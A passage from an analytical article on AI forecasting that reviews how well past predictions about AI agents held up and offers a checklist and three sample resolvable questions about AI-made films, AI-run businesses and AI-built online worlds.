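He was much more cautious about his own tasks. He gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year an agent could rebuild one of Epoch AI's interactive web tools well enough to use, and 5% that it could write a newsletter article to his liking after two rounds of comments. Those low odds look sensible so far. In October, Epoch AI's staff would have rejected or revised every interactive tool and short report that agents produced for them, though the tasks weren't identical. He therefore underestimated agents on well-defined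 software tasks but was about right, or at least not too pessimistic, about finished work.

### What the errors have in common

The forecasts that predicted too early a date are mostly about complete jobs in which every stage has to work. A forecaster who sees a convincing video clip can easily overlook the script, the continuity and the 400 lines of corrections. The forecasts that predicted too late a date are about single skills, such as writing an essay, that developers can train and test directly. *AI 2027* is a partial exception because its forecast for OSWorld, which tests a skill of this kind, was slightly too early.

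Suleyman, Altman, Amodei and Musk all ran AI companies when they made their forecasts, and such companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The surveyed researchers had less to gain from predicting an early date. This list probably makes forecasters look more reckless than they are on average, because forecasts become famous for being bold.

Three of the 16 verdicts depended entirely on loose wording in the forecast. At least four of the open ones could still depend on the meaning of a vague term: "great" for Musk's game, "comparable" for Alexander's film, "good enough" for the bestseller and "calibre" for the bet. Altman's forecast has no date, so it can never be proved wrong.

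### Writing a question that can be resolved

The Epoch AI researcher's forecasts are a useful model because he named actual tasks, said how many rounds of comments the agent would get, set a standard for success (that he would use the result) and gave dated probabilities. Their main weakness is that he is the only judge and his taste may change.

- Name the finished product and its minimum size.
- List what people may do, and require a log of everything they did.
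- Name the judges and the pass mark, preferably with human work for comparison.
- Limit the time, the money and the number of attempts.
- Give an exact deadline, and say how long the result has to last.
- Decide the awkward cases in advance, such as a private demonstration or a run that stops early.

Before publishing the question, its author can invent three or four borderline outcomes and ask two people to resolve each one independently. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. These three examples follow the checklist.

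Will an AI agent make a film of at least 80 minutes by 31 December 2028, from a prompt of no more than 500 words, with no other human input and a budget of $100,000? The organizer must announce each run before it starts, and only the first three runs per model count. One hundred regular cinema-goers, who don't know which film an AI made, watch and rate it alongside five randomly chosen films that opened in at least 500 US cinemas that year. The answer is yes if the AI film's average rating is at least as high as that of the third-highest-rated human film. A film that only its developer has seen doesn't count.

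By 31 December 2028, will an AI agent that starts a business with $10,000 and no product or customers make at least $10,000 in profit within twelve months? People may sign legal documents and pass identity checks, but may not choose products, set prices or deal with customers. Costs include model fees, refunds and a market wage for any human help. Sales to anyone who knows about the experiment don't count. The organizer starts five businesses on the same day, and an outside accountant checks the books 60 days after the year ends, once most refunds have come in. The answer is yes if at least three of the five reach the profit target.

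By 31 December 2028, will an AI agent build an online world for at least eight simultaneous players from a one-page brief, within 30 days and a $20,000 budget, and then run it for 90 days? People may pay for the servers and handle reports of abuse, but may not change the code, artwork or rules. The organizer announces one attempt in advance and invites 500 strangers who play online games. The answer is yes if the world is available 99% of the time, no more than 1% of players lose saved progress, and at least 20% of players come back a week after their first visit. The answer is no if the organizer has to close the world early for safety reasons.
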